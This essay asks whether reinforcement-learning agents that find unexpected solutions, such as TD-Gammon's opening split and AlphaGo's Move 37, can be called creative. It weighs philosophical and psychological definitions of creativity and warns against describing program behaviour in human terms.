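# Can reinforcement-learning agents that find unexpected solutions be called creative?

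## How reinforcement learning produces solutions nobody planned

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program tries actions without being told which are right, receives a numerical score for the results, and is adjusted by a learning rule towards the actions that scored higher. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, look for faster algorithms and new mathematics. Some of these programs found solutions that their designers did not foresee. The best known is probably Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. The move surprised professional players, and many people who saw it called it creative.

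Calling a reinforcement-learning (RL) program creative credits it with something beyond the solution itself and affects what people expect from it next. Someone who solves one problem creatively will probably cope when the problem changes a little. A program that found its solution by luck, or by trying everything, may not, and people who rely on it to do so may be disappointed. Most definitions of creativity require novelty and value, and some also depend on how the maker arrived at the result. Applying any of them to an RL program requires some knowledge of how such programs find solutions.

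### Agents, rewards and exploration

The agent is the program that acts, and the term does not imply intentions or understanding. Its environment is everything it acts on, such as a game board and the opponent, or a simulated robot arm. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new situation and a reward, a number the designers chose to represent success. In a board game, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the learned rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

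Rewards often arrive late, and designers usually want the agent to reach them sooner, so they discount delayed rewards. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r that arrives after n steps counts as r × γⁿ. Training pushes the policy towards a high expected sum of these discounted rewards. If γ is close to 0, almost nothing counts beyond the next step or two, but distant rewards keep nearly their full value as γ approaches 1.

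An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best tends to settle on the first action that earns a reward and never try better ones. Agents therefore need exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not rate best. In the simplest scheme, the agent follows its policy on most steps and picks a random action on a small fraction of them.

In games, an agent can also train through self-play, where it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents therefore improve as it does, and nobody has to supply records of expert games.

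### A shortcut, with numbers

Suppose an agent moves on a grid and earns 10 points for reaching a goal. It has already learned a route of ten steps, which is the only route its designers know about. They overlooked a gap in a wall, and through that gap the goal is four steps away. With a discount of 0.9 per step the two routes are worth:

- known route: 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5
- shortcut: 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6

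The shortcut scores nearly twice as high by the designers' own measure. Without discounting, both routes would score 10, and the reward would not lead training to favour either. The designers' choice of discount had therefore already determined that a shortcut would score higher if the agent found one.

The agent still has to find the shortcut. Suppose it can move in four directions and picks one at random on one step in ten. Any particular direction that the policy does not favour then has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025. The shortcut begins with three such moves in a row, after which a one-way passage carries the agent to the goal, so the chance of taking it is 0.025³, or one in 64,000 tries. Someone who watched the agent for an afternoon would very likely conclude that it always takes the long way round. Over a million tries, though, the agent should find the shortcut about 16 times,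 and the chance that it never does is around one in six million.

Learning then makes the rare event routine, working backwards from the goal. Suppose the learning rule values each move by the best continuation found so far. The third move of the shortcut leads straight into the passage, so its value when the agent reaches that point is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Once a few successes have raised the agent's estimate far enough, the policy favours that move, and its probability rises from 0.025 to 0.925. The agent then needs only two lucky moves, and its chance of taking the shortcut rises to about one in 1,700 per try. When the policy also favours the second move, the chance is about one in 47. Once it favours the first move too, the agent takes the shortcut on roughly four tries in five and misses it on the rest only because it is still exploring.

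The agent can find the gap without any concept of a gap or a wall. Unplanned solutions are an ordinary product of reinforcement learning, because training is meant to find a better route if the environment contains one that exploration can reach. Whether the solution is unexpected depends on what the observer knows. A colleague who had spotted the gap on the map would have predicted this behaviour.

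If the shortcut needed ten exploratory moves in a row instead of three, random choice would find it about once in ten thousand trillion tries, which is effectively never. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for a long and intricate solution. The search must have been guided by rewards along the way, a look-ahead procedure, or a network that applies what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

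### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon player that Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, was an early program that surprised experts in this way. In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to take all of them off the board wins. A player who lands on a point with a single opposing checker "hits" it and sends it back to the far end of the track. Two or more checkers on a point are safe, and the opponent cannot land there.

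Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) that takes in a board position and puts out an estimate of how the game will end. To make a move, the program scores every legal play for the roll, about 20 on average, and picks the one with the highest estimate. During training it did this for both sides. After each move a learning rule changed the weights:

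w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate at move k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction applies to earlier positions. If the estimated chance of a White win goes from 0.50 to 0.60 in one move, the rule treats the 0.50 as too low and adjusts the weights so that similar positions will score a little higher. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. This result is the only outside information about winning and losing that the rule receives, and over many games the rule passes it back to the opening moves.

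The network started with random weights, and its first games often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. It learned elementary tactics such as hitting and playing safe within a few thousand games, and subtler ones after some tens of thousands. It always made the move it rated highest, so it did no exploring in the strict sense, but the dice led it to positions that its own choices would not have reached. Tesauro notes that in games without dice, a program training against itself can settle into a narrow range of positions and a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

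TD-Gammon's surprising choice came in the opening, with a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. Experts of the day "slotted", which means they used the 1 to move a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. They accepted a good chance of being hit in order to try to secure a valuable point next turn. Robertie (1983), in *In the Beginning*, reviewed the recent matches of 16 leading players and found that they slotted every time with 2-1 and 5-1, and 98% of the time with 4-1. TD-Gammon preferred to "split", using the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers, which is much less risky.

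Experts could check this with a rollout, in which a computer plays out the position after each candidate move several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. In 1992 the magazine *Inside Backgammon* published TD-Gammon's rollouts, and splitting had the better average result. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting with these rolls had almost disappeared from tournament play. He gives another case from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's choice placed two of the checkers quite differently, and in its rollout that choice averaged nearly a tenth of a point better.

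This evidence has an obvious weakness, because the program that proposed the moves also evaluated them. Kit Woolsey, one of the strongest players of the time, points out in *Opening Rolls* (1995) that a slotted checker, once hit, often leads to a "back game", a long defensive struggle from deep in the opponent's territory. A program that plays back games badly will lose too many of them in its rollouts and so underrate slotting. Woolsey already thought slotting and splitting were about equal with 2-1, though he accepted that splitting was clearly better with 4-1 and a bit better with 5-1.

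He was about right. As later programs got better at back games, the slot gained ground with all three rolls, Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, reports, and with 2-1 it became the preferred play again. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, gives figures from rollouts with a different program, Gnu Backgammon, in points won per game at a stake of one point:

| Opening roll | Slot | Split |
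|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 |

These differences are so small that no human could have determined the better play from experience. Measuring them took 46,656 simulated games per play, according to the companion page *Rollouts of Opening Moves*. TD-Gammon's choice has held up for 4-1 and, narrowly, for 5-1, but has since been reversed for 2-1.

The split that surprised experts when TD-Gammon played it in 1992 was not new either. Robertie writes that it had been the accepted way to play a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s, when a generation of aggressive players, many of them from the chess world, drove it out of use.

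### What went in, what came out, and what people made of it

People who call a program creative, and people who deny it, often fail to distinguish what the designers supplied, what the program found through training, and what observers read into the result.

Tesauro supplied the rules, the reward, the shape of the network and the learning rule. His first networks received only the raw board position, and after 200,000 games they played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program that had learned from expert games. For the versions that played the champions, starting with 1.0, Tesauro added hand-made features that encoded expert concepts, and from version 2.0 on the program also looked ahead before moving. The claim that it taught itself from nothing is therefore true only of the early experiments, not of the program that changed expert play.

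The game itself may have contributed more than the learning method did. To test this, Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, did without reinforcement learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they shifted the original 5% of the way towards it, then repeated the procedure. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. They explain that backgammon suits self-play unusually well: the dice spread the games over many positions, every game ends with a winner, and the lead can change until late, so a slightly better player keeps getting chances to show it. This is good evidence that competent backgammon does not need Tesauro's learning rule, but weaker evidence about the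 moves that impressed the experts, because a network that loses most of its games to a moderately good opponent plays far worse than TD-Gammon, which in its version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

Training produced a set of weights that the program used to rank moves, and its preference for splitting came from those weights. This preference went against expert custom at the time, so the program cannot have learned it by copying that custom. Later rollouts provide independent evidence of its value, at least for 4-1.

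Robertie thought that TD-Gammon had come up with genuinely novel strategies in a few cases. Woolsey, whom Tesauro quotes, called it "a smart machine which learns from experience" in much the way people do, and thought its judgment of when to play boldly or safely was far better than his own. Both were expert opinions based on close study of its games. The claim about playing strength could be tested, but wins, losses and rollouts could not confirm the comparison with human learning.

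Other players saw the programs split with three opening rolls and wrongly concluded that slotting was generally a mistake. According to the backgammon publisher The Gammon Press, they began to miss strong slotting plays throughout the opening and middle game. The players had based their general rule on the programs' choices in a handful of first-move positions.

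## The criteria proposed for creativity

TD-Gammon's opening split went against the practice of the best players of its day, and it was the better play for at least one roll. Whether that counts as creative depends on the definition. Psychologists mostly define creativity by the result alone, so a backgammon move, a poem or a proof can qualify regardless of who or what produced it. Philosophers more often also consider how the result was produced, and several of their accounts rule out every present program.

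### New, surprising and valuable

The usual starting point is what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012. It requires a result to be both original and effective, and a result is effective if it works or suits its task. Requiring both excludes original nonsense as well as competent but routine work.

In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco discuss how to turn originality and effectiveness into a score. Suppose judges rate each from 0 to 1 and give a random string of letters 0.9 for originality and 0 for effectiveness. The average is 0.45, which is far too high. Kim and Runco use a weighted geometric mean instead. It multiplies the two ratings, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, so a zero on either makes the score zero.

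The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work has shaped much of the debate about creative computers, defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Patent offices similarly require an invention to be useful, previously undisclosed and not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) based a definition of creativity on these rules, multiplying ratings for novelty, utility and surprise. The patent rule has an advantage over most definitions of creativity because it specifies whose surprise counts.

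The value criterion also needs a stated standard. Some philosophers deny that creative things must be valuable, but anyone who keeps the criterion has to say whether value is judged by the agent's reward, the designers' aim or the opinion of experts, because an agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Novelty also depends on whom the idea is new to. Newton worked out the calculus independently of Leibniz, and his work would still be creative if Leibniz had done it first, seemingly because Newton did not copy it. Boden therefore separates psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats the psychological kind as more fundamental, since anything new in history is also new to its maker.

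For RL agents, the requirement of psychological novelty excludes little except copying. Everything an agent learns from random initial weights is new to it, including solutions its designers already knew. TD-Gammon's split with a 2-1 meets the requirement because the program did not take it from the experts of the time, but it is not historically novel, since the play was known at least 150 years earlier.

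Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they arise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. Her other two types depend on a conceptual space, a set of basic elements and the rules for combining them, such as chess or a style of jazz. Exploratory creativity finds something new inside such a space. Dickens did this when he piled seven adjectives onto Scrooge, because English grammar had always allowed it. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old space excluded. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

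Whether a solution is exploratory or transformational in Boden's sense depends on how one defines the conceptual space. If the space is the rules of backgammon, TD-Gammon's plays were exploratory at most, because it could make only legal ones. If the space is expert opening play as of 1985, when slotting was close to compulsory, a program that splits has broken a rule. But Boden defines her types of creativity by the process in the creator's mind, and a program cannot drop a constraint that it never followed, as TD-Gammon never followed this one. It can still cause people to drop theirs, as TD-Gammon did. Anyone who calls an agent's solution transformational should therefore name the rule that changed and say who had been following it.

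### Measuring surprise

Novelty depends on what has existed before, while surprise depends on what an observer expected, so either can occur without the other. One measure of surprise, from information theory, is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the observer gave the outcome before it happened. An outcome with an even chance has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits.

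TD-Gammon's split in the 2-1 opening could have surprised one observer much more than another, though the move was equally old in both cases. An observer who had followed the matches that Robertie reviewed, in which nobody split, might have given the split a 1 in 100 chance, which corresponds to 6.6 bits of surprise. A player from before the fashion for slotting might have given it a 90% chance, which corresponds to 0.15 bits.

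By contrast, a random 20-digit number has almost certainly never been written down before, but it surprises no one. The surprise the formula gives depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Any particular number has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, which gives 66 bits, but an observer who expected "some number without a pattern" gave that outcome a probability close to 1, so its surprise is close to zero. An honest user of the formula therefore fixes the description before looking.

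The measure also fails for transformational ideas, the most ambitious part of Boden's theory. These ideas seemed impossible beforehand, and a probability of zero gives infinite surprise. In practice, this means that the observer had not listed the outcome as a possibility, and the formula cannot measure how far it was from the possibilities that were listed.

A high score may also reflect a poor forecaster, as with the grid agent's shortcut, so surprise is weak evidence about the agent alone.

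### How the result came about

Berys Gaut, who defends process criteria, imagines someone who accidentally knocks over a set of paints in a studio. The paint spills onto a canvas and makes a beautiful, original picture. The picture meets every product criterion, yet few people would call the person creative. Gaut concludes that a creative maker acts on purpose, with some understanding of the work and some judgement of whether it is good.

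Brainard makes a similar point in *What is Creativity?* with a canvas covered in beautiful splashes of paint. The canvas is creative if Jackson Pollock painted it deliberately, but not if a muralist put it down to protect the floor, even though it could look the same in either case. Brainard infers that creativity belongs primarily to processes, and that products and people are creative because of the processes behind them.

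The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that judges should not need to know where a product came from to decide whether it is creative. This position is consistent and spares judges from guessing about hidden processes. But it also means that the spilled paint counts as creative, which most people will not accept. A test based only on the product therefore seems to leave something out, though it is harder to say what.

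A creative result can be partly, but not entirely, due to luck. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that an unconscious process runs mechanically through combinations of ideas, which the conscious mind can then examine. The chemist Linus Pauling recommended having many ideas and learning which to throw away. If chance may supply ideas to a mathematician, it may also supply possible solutions to an agent that explores by making random moves. Someone who spilled the paint, saw that the result was good and learned to do it again would have a much stronger claim to creativity than Gaut's clumsy visitor, and reinforcement learning works in roughly this way.

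Gaut also excludes mechanical search. A thief who tries all 10,000 codes on a safe will open it, with a clear purpose and no need of luck, but nobody would call that creative. The routine requires no judgment along the way. Every computer program follows rules, but this need not rule out creativity. *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* points to traditional art in which people create by following rules. The thief's search isn't creative because the thief has no idea which codes are more promising. TD-Gammon also went through every legal play, but unlike the thief, it could rank its options by its learned estimate, even in positions it had never met.

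### Does the maker have to mean it?

Conscious purpose is a harder criterion for a program to meet. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) examine the claim that a creator must act on goals that it consciously represents and wants. One argument for this claim is that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do. Another is that "this sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense in ordinary speech.

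Pearson and colleagues reply that ordinary usage has changed. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of books and in a large collection of online news, and found that its use had risen recently in both, sharply in books from about 2017. This evidence is weak because the phrase also appears in sentences denying that AI is creative, as they acknowledge, and because it can simply name a type of software.

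Pearson and colleagues' better argument explains why accidents do not count as creative without bringing in consciousness. They start with an example from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in which someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord. The notes harmonise, which is neither an accident nor something the guitar intended. Pearson and colleagues add that one good result is not enough, because a creative system must be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Spilled paint that happens to form a picture fails this test because it gives no reason to expect a second picture. A stated intention is good evidence of such an ability, as are repeated success, an explanation of the work afterwards, a design meant for the purpose, and adjustment to obstacles, but none of these is necessary.

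Brainard's example of Ted challenges the view that creativity requires a lasting trait. Ted, a teenager who does nothing but watch short videos, one day has an idea for a funny one, makes props, films it with a sibling and posts it. He then goes back to watching and never makes another. He did something creative without being a creative person. Pearson and colleagues consider Emily Brontë and *Wuthering Heights*, and argue that writing a novel involves so many smaller creative feats that we can infer she could have written another. The same reasoning works for Ted, whose video took several steps and some problem-solving. It works less well for a single move in a board game, which doesn't show a series of smaller feats, so the evidence has to come from what the agent does in other positions.

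Runco, who helped establish the standard definition, has since revisited it. He now finds authenticity and intentionality the most useful additions for distinguishing human creativity from the machine kind, and he calls AI output "artificial creativity" even when it is original and effective. The paint spill was a counterexample to the old definition long before chatbots, so it would be a little unfair to accuse him of changing the rules once machines began to meet them. But a condition used mainly to separate humans from machines cannot also be independent evidence that machines lack creativity.

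### Curiosity, bodies and social practices

Other philosophers argue that creativity requires a particular kind of motive. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard says it requires curiosity, by which she means a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge and understanding. She told the University of Alabama at Birmingham that ChatGPT could qualify as creative if creativity only required making new things of value. In her view, current AI lacks both the curiosity and the agency that creativity needs.

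RL researchers sometimes add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and call it curiosity. An agent trained this way behaves in some ways like a curious animal, but its designers chose the reward, and Brainard's condition concerns what the agent wants. The word "exploration" is also misleading here, because in RL it includes random actions, whereas Brainard, who describes creativity as successful exploration, has in mind someone who sets out to learn something.

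The best reply to Brainard is that people can be inventive without being driven by curiosity at the start. Paul MacCready said he took up the problem of human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay off a debt, and his prize-winning machine was no less inventive for it. Brainard could answer that the debt gave him a reason to become curious and did not replace the curiosity. This is plausible for MacCready, but it makes the curiosity condition hard to test, because almost anyone who solves a hard problem will have wanted to know the answer at some point.

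A more demanding criterion is that a creative agent must have a living body. The argument for it comes from enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind that explains thought through the activity of living things. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Nothing is good or bad for an RL agent in this way, and a designer could simply reverse its reward. On this view, the agent's solutions have value for its designers but not for the agent itself. Enactivism does not have to exclude machines, since an artificial system that maintained itself and adapted to its surroundings might meet the criterion. One objection is that it seems possible to describe a brilliant proof and its discovery in full without mentioning whether the discoverer had to keep itself alive.

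A survey in *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity* (Moruzzi, 2022) provides some evidence that the physical presence of artificial systems working with human artists contributes to people's judgments of how creative the systems are. This is a reason to distrust impressions of both robots and programs without bodies, but it does not show that having a body makes anything more creative.

The last proposed criterion is a place in a social practice. On this view, a chess move or a sonata has meaning only in relation to what other people do, and someone has to recognise the new thing and take it up. Bozenhard's *Criss-Crossing Creativity* develops a similar account from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, and uses it to argue against both those who reserve creativity for humans and those who exaggerate what deep learning has done. TD-Gammon meets this criterion fairly well, since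 tournament players adopted its openings. Neglected work is a problem for the criterion. A manuscript that lies in a drawer for a century has no influence until someone finds it, and it would be strange if finding it made the author creative in retrospect.

Functionalists, who define a capacity by what it does and not by what it is made of, reply that each of these conditions builds a fact about human beings into the definition of creativity. The clear cases of creativity known so far come from humans, who are conscious, curious, alive and members of societies. Functionalists argue that this doesn't make those traits necessary for creativity, just as birds having feathers doesn't make feathers necessary for flight.

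Understanding and evaluation affect what a maker does next. A maker who understands why a solution works can usually adapt it, and one who can tell good solutions from bad will discard failures. Both criteria therefore belong in any account of creativity meant to predict behaviour. Consciousness and a living body may matter a great deal for whether a program deserves praise, but nobody has shown that two agents with the same abilities would go on to solve different problems because only one of them was conscious.

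### Tests written for machines

The oldest objection to creative computers dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She argued that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that computers frequently surprised him, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He went further in a BBC broadcast the next year, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he was inclined to credit the machine with originating it.

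Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a different question from the one Lovelace raised, since she never mentioned surprise. An artist who breaks with every convention surprises nobody if nobody is looking, while someone who follows instructions to the letter can astonish a crowd if the instructions were written for that purpose. Unpredictability is also far too common to show originality, since even an attentive mother cannot foresee what her toddler will do next. Delacroix adds that to originate something is to start something, so the new thing must influence what others go on to do.

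Turing's discussion of learning machines in the same 1950 paper offers a better answer. Tesauro knew how to order a program to adjust its estimates, but he did not know how to order it to prefer the split and never did so. Lovelace's claim still holds in the sense that every change to the weights followed his rule, but it no longer implies that the designer already knew whatever the machine produces.

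In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Ada Lovelace's objection into the Lovelace test. A program passes if it produces an output that is not a hardware fluke, can repeat it, and its designers cannot explain how it did so. The designers may take their time and use everything they know about the program's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

Requiring that designers be unable to explain their program's output was a severe test for the hand-written programs of the period. Neural networks make the test either trivial or impossible to pass, depending on what counts as an explanation. Suppose Tesauro had stopped training his backgammon network after a hundred games. It would have made some absurd moves, and repeated them whenever the same position and roll came up, and nobody could have found the reason by inspecting the weights. If that counts as a failure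 to explain, a terrible backgammon player passes the test. On this reading, a program could also lose its creativity without changing at all, because someone had invented a better tool for examining networks. If the designers may instead answer by listing every multiplication between the board and the chosen move, they can explain everything and no program will ever pass.

Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test of 2014 drops the requirement that a program's designers be unable to explain its output. A human judge asks for a story, picture or other work that meets constraints the judge chooses, and can keep making the constraints harder. This tests whether the program can handle requests its designers did not prepare for, which is more useful to know than whether they can explain what it produces.

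Graeme Ritchie's 2007 criteria apply to a program's whole output, not just its best-known successes. Judges rate how typical each item is of its kind and how good it is, then compare the items with the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's construction. The criteria use ratios based on these judgments, such as the share of outputs that are good, or the share of good ones that were not in the inspiring set. If a joke generator prints 1,000 jokes and three are funny, someone who sees only those three will badly overrate it, but the share of good outputs is only 0.3%. The ratios are less informative about novelty when an agent learns entirely from self-play, because there may be no inspiring set, in which case everything the agent does counts as new.

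Simon Colton, who built a painting program called The Painting Fool, proposed in 2008 that people will accept software as creative only if it appears to have skill, appreciation and imagination. Skill is the ability to make something, appreciation the ability to judge whether it is good, and imagination the ability to go beyond what others have done. He compared these to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed. TD-Gammon plainly had skill. Its estimate of the chance of winning was a narrow kind of appreciation, because the program could not rate a move as elegant or interesting. Observers would disagree about whether it had imagination. Colton's conditions concern how people perceive software, so they don't establish whether it is creative.

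### From interpolation to invention

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, has described three ascending levels of creativity in talks and interviews. Interpolation produces something between known examples, such as a new picture of a cat from many old ones. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples in a direction they already suggest, and Hassabis puts AlphaGo's new strategies at this level. Invention, the highest level, would be coming up with a game as good as Go.

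The highest of the three levels is easy to recognise, but the lower two, falling between existing examples and going beyond them, are hard to tell apart. A picture or a game position has many features, and a new one will usually fall outside the range of the old ones on some combination of them. The classification also depends on which examples are used for comparison. For an agent that learns by self-play, these could be the games it played in training or the games humans have recorded, and the same move may be placed at different levels depending on the choice.

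The philosopher Toby Ord has a more exact term, hyperpolation, for generalising into a new dimension. If someone has measured the height of a hill at several points along a straight path, estimating the height between those points is interpolation, and estimating it beyond them along the path is extrapolation. Hyperpolation is estimating the height off to the side of the path, where the measurements give no direct guidance.

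In the spring of 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi used this idea in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* to judge agents built on large language models. Such a model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an agent runs the model in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a program that executes code. The paper distinguishes functionalist creativity, which people can judge from the output alone, from ontological creativity, which also depends on the process, the maker and the maker's relation to a society.

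They accept that these agents have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory types. One of their examples is a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 conjectured after finding a pattern in simpler expressions. They also accept that agents can now evaluate their own attempts and try again, which resembles a standard psychological model of the creative process. But they argue that the agents lack transformational creativity, which they say requires hyperpolation and the ability to invent a new principle to fit the evidence. A language model picks each step by predicting a likely continuation, so in their view it stays within the space of human ideas.

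This argument is too hasty, because Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves observe that a product can be creative even though every step towards it was standard. A long chain of ordinary steps may well produce something found in no human text. They also make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from human patterns, and reinforcement learning can be that kind of training. They consider how to test for transformational creativity at all an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. Their denial is therefore a prediction to compare with what newer systems have done, and it cannot settle a case in advance.

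On the ontological side, they find three things missing. The agents have no motivation of their own, and the curiosity bonuses of RL are only a synthetic version of it. Experience after release does not change the underlying model. The agents also have neither intentions nor a personality. The point about experience applies differently to an agent such as TD-Gammon, whose weights changed after every move of its training games. It acquired its preference for splitting during training and only applied what it had learned in its matches against champions, so if anything creative happened, it happened in training.

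### Six questions for every case

Evidence can help answer the six questions below, but no experiment with a game or an algorithm will settle whether creativity needs consciousness. The six answers can differ widely for a single discovery, as they do for TD-Gammon's split.

1. New to whom? The split was new to the program and out of fashion among the experts of 1992, but with a 2-1 it was not new in history.

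2. Surprising to whom? It surprised players who had grown up with slotting. The answer should name the observer and, where possible, the probability that the observer would have given the outcome beforehand.

3. Valuable by what standard? By the standard of rollouts, the split has held up with a 4-1 but not with a 2-1, so value can change with the quality of the judge.

4. Found by what process? TD-Gammon's preference came from self-play. This excludes copying from the experts of the day, and it excludes pure luck, because the program made the same choice again and again.

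5. Flexible under change? An agent that has found something general should cope when the situation changes in a way that leaves the principle intact. TD-Gammon handled most new positions well, apart from back games. Changed rules would have been a harder test.

6. Evaluated by the agent itself? TD-Gammon scored its own options, and nobody told it that splitting was good. But winning was the only thing it could value, and Tesauro had chosen that for it.

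## Human words for machine behaviour, and the simpler explanations to rule out

Observers often describe an agent with verbs that imply how it found its solution or whether it could adapt it, but these are questions for experiments. A writer who says TD-Gammon "realised" slotting was too risky, for example, is assuming an explanation of how it came to prefer the split. The program computed an estimate for each legal play and picked the play with the highest estimate. Whether that amounts to realising anything is the point in dispute.

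### Names that assume the ability

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", and so assumed what they needed to show. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He suggested that a researcher who had named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that the loop did some part of understanding.

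Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this complaint and finds that the habit persists decades later. One of her examples comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and said that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of one game. Under McDermott's rule, we would say instead that AlphaGo computes an estimate of its chance of winning, and that the estimate did not clearly favour AlphaGo until late in the game. This wording keeps everything Silver could have read off the program and drops only the suggestion that AlphaGo had some idea of what winning is.

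Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing, so they may not be harmless shorthand even among people who know how a program works. She also proposes checking whether a program can apply a skill in other contexts. People who have learned something usually can, so a program that cannot has not learned in the human sense of the word.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, because these terms bring in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include training techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They also object to speculation presented as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a common step in training neural networks, credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift",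 but never defined the term precisely enough to measure it. A later paper repeated the idea as well known, although other work suggests that it may be wrong. A caption such as "the agent learned to plan ahead", under a video of a surprising solution, has the same fault if nobody has tested for planning.

Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to ban these comparisons, and they admit to the same faults in their own papers. They praise the paper on dropout, another training technique, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, later analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human terms were common, and becoming more common, in research on language models.

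People need very little prompting to anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits to things that may lack them. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the example of Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary carts that follow simple rules. One such cart has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and more light makes a motor run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart swerves away from a lamp and looks afraid of it. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the cart turns towards the lamp, speeds up and looks aggressive.

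According to *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), people are more likely to anthropomorphise a system when they don't know in detail how it works or when it does something unexpected. An unexpected solution from a neural network usually meets both conditions. An observer's impression of insight is therefore weakest as evidence when the solution is unexpected, which is also when people most want to rely on it.

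### Deep Blue's odd move

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a strange rook move in a lost position, and its team resigned after Kasparov's reply. In the popular account, a bug caused the move, Kasparov took it for deep thought, and he was so shaken that he resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn.

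The bug is the best-supported part of the story. Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who designed Deep Blue, described it to Nate Silver for the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, and again on the radio in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). Campbell recalled that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would have prolonged the game, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random move, which was really bad. His account is first-hand, but he gave it some fifteen years after the event.

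The evidence for Kasparov's reaction is thinner. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He thought the episode might have led Kasparov to overestimate the machine in the second game, but said he did not know if this theory was true. Kasparov rejected it, telling Foo through his aide Mig Greengard that the move had no effect on his later play. Greengard blamed a different move, a very strong one in the second game, with which Deep Blue avoided a trap Kasparov had set that computers normally fell into. After that, Kasparov assumed the machine would not have left him a way to draw.

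Later accounts mixed up the two moves. In a 2012 article for *Wired*, Finley linked the bug to a grandmaster's praise for a refined move "of defending while ahead". That praise cannot describe the first game, because Deep Blue was losing it. TIME linked the bug to the second game. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* more carefully describes the claim that the bug decided the match as speculation.

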